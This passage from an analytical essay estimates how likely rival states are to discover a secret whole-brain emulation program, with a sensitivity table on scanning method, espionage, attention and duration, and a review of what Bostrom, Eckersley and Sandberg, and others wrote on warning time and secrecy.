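The low and high cases change every assumption at once, so they do not show which one affects the result most. The next table starts from a middle case for the human program using fast light microscopy and changes one assumption in each row. The middle case assumes a 3 percent yearly chance of discovering the purpose, a two-thirds chance that a capable rival is paying attention, and a duration of fifteen years. Together these give a 24 percent chance that a rival discovers the purpose in time.

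| Assumption changed | From | To | Chance that a rival discovers the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning method | fast light microscopy | electron microscopy | rises from 24% to 88% |
| Yearly chance of discovery | 1% | 9% | 9% to 50% |
| Attention | one in three | certain | 12% to 37% |
| Duration | 10 years | 25 years | 18% to 36% |

The electron microscopy row uses a yearly chance of 13 percent, the geometric mean of that program's low and high cases, and assumes rivals are certain to notice the plant.

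The estimate depends most on the scanning method. The choice of method depends on whether light-sheet imaging becomes as fast as hoped, which university laboratories will probably show publicly.

After that, the result depends mostly on leaks and espionage, which account for about 7 of the 9 percentage points in the high case for purpose. These channels also have the poorest data. Grimes's three cases alone give rates that differ by a factor of 60. Studying how often staff have betrayed secret biological or computing projects of a few hundred to a few thousand people would improve the estimate more than refining the figures for microscopes.

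Attention is the one assumption that rivals can change. If it falls from two thirds to one third, the chance of discovery halves, but an intelligence service could raise its attention by hiring a handful of people who know the field. In the case most favorable to concealment, which combines low attention with the low yearly chances, rivals have about a 5 percent chance of discovering a human program's purpose in fifteen years. In the least favorable case, the chance is 75 percent. The range is wide because the evidence is poor, and an analyst who reported a single number would overstate what is known.

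### What earlier writers expected

Earlier writers on emulation have mostly asked a related question, how much warning the world would get before the first emulation. Nick Bostrom discussed it in his 2014 book on superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online summary of two of the book's sections, he argues that the warning depends on the order in which three technologies mature: scanning, the translation of scans into models, and the hardware to run the models.

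The order in which scanning, translation and hardware are completed also affects secrecy. If scanning comes last, the final step is a large plant, which is the part of the program that outsiders can see most easily. If hardware comes last, rivals can follow its progress through the computer industry. If translation comes last, a state could already have its scans and computers, and a few dozen people at desks might make the decisive advance. A state that scanned a brain openly and then solved translation in secret would give almost no warning. This order is quite possible, since translation is still unsolved.

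A commenter on the same summary adds a reason to expect emulation to arrive suddenly. It copies something that already works, while most technologies improve gradually because people design them step by step. The commenter compares it to picking the lock on a store of advanced machinery, where years of better tools yield nothing until the door opens. A rival watching for partial results might see few before the emulation worked.

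The summary also refers readers to the economist Robin Hanson on how the order of the three technologies would affect society. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg have written about a related case in which software is the last obstacle, so that cheap computers could run many copies of the first success at once. A rival that discovered the program late would be worse off in this case, because it would have less time to respond after the breakthrough.

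*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) comes closest to asking whether secrecy is a good idea. It tentatively favors developing emulation with open scientific methods and free software, provided that the computers running emulations can be kept secure. If they cannot, openness may be more dangerous. A secret program also depends on computer security, because an emulation is a set of files. A rival that broke into the program's computers could steal a working copy as well as proof that one existed, whereas the Soviet Union still had to build a bomb after stealing the designs.

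Bostrom also gives a reason for wanting secrecy. *Superintelligence 27*, a later installment of the reading group, summarizes his argument that emulation would extend the lead of whoever was ahead in developing it, and might let that group then build AI with little interference. A government that believed this would gain more from hiding this work than from hiding most weapons programs, and its rivals would have more reason to look for it.

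None of these arguments includes a detection lag or a probability to compare with the figures above. The most specific forecast of a warning is in *Whole brain emulation*, by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. The organization expects researchers to emulate simple animals such as the roundworm before humans, which would give society some time to prepare.

Rivals would learn from that warning that emulation was becoming possible, but not which state was attempting it. They would get the warning only if whoever emulated the animals published the result. If university laboratories emulate a fly and then a mouse, governments will probably start looking for human programs, and the attention assumption will rise for every state. If a state emulated its mouse in secret, rivals would get no such warning, and on the estimates above even a rival that was already looking would have only an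 8 to 52 percent chance of discovering the purpose of the mouse program.
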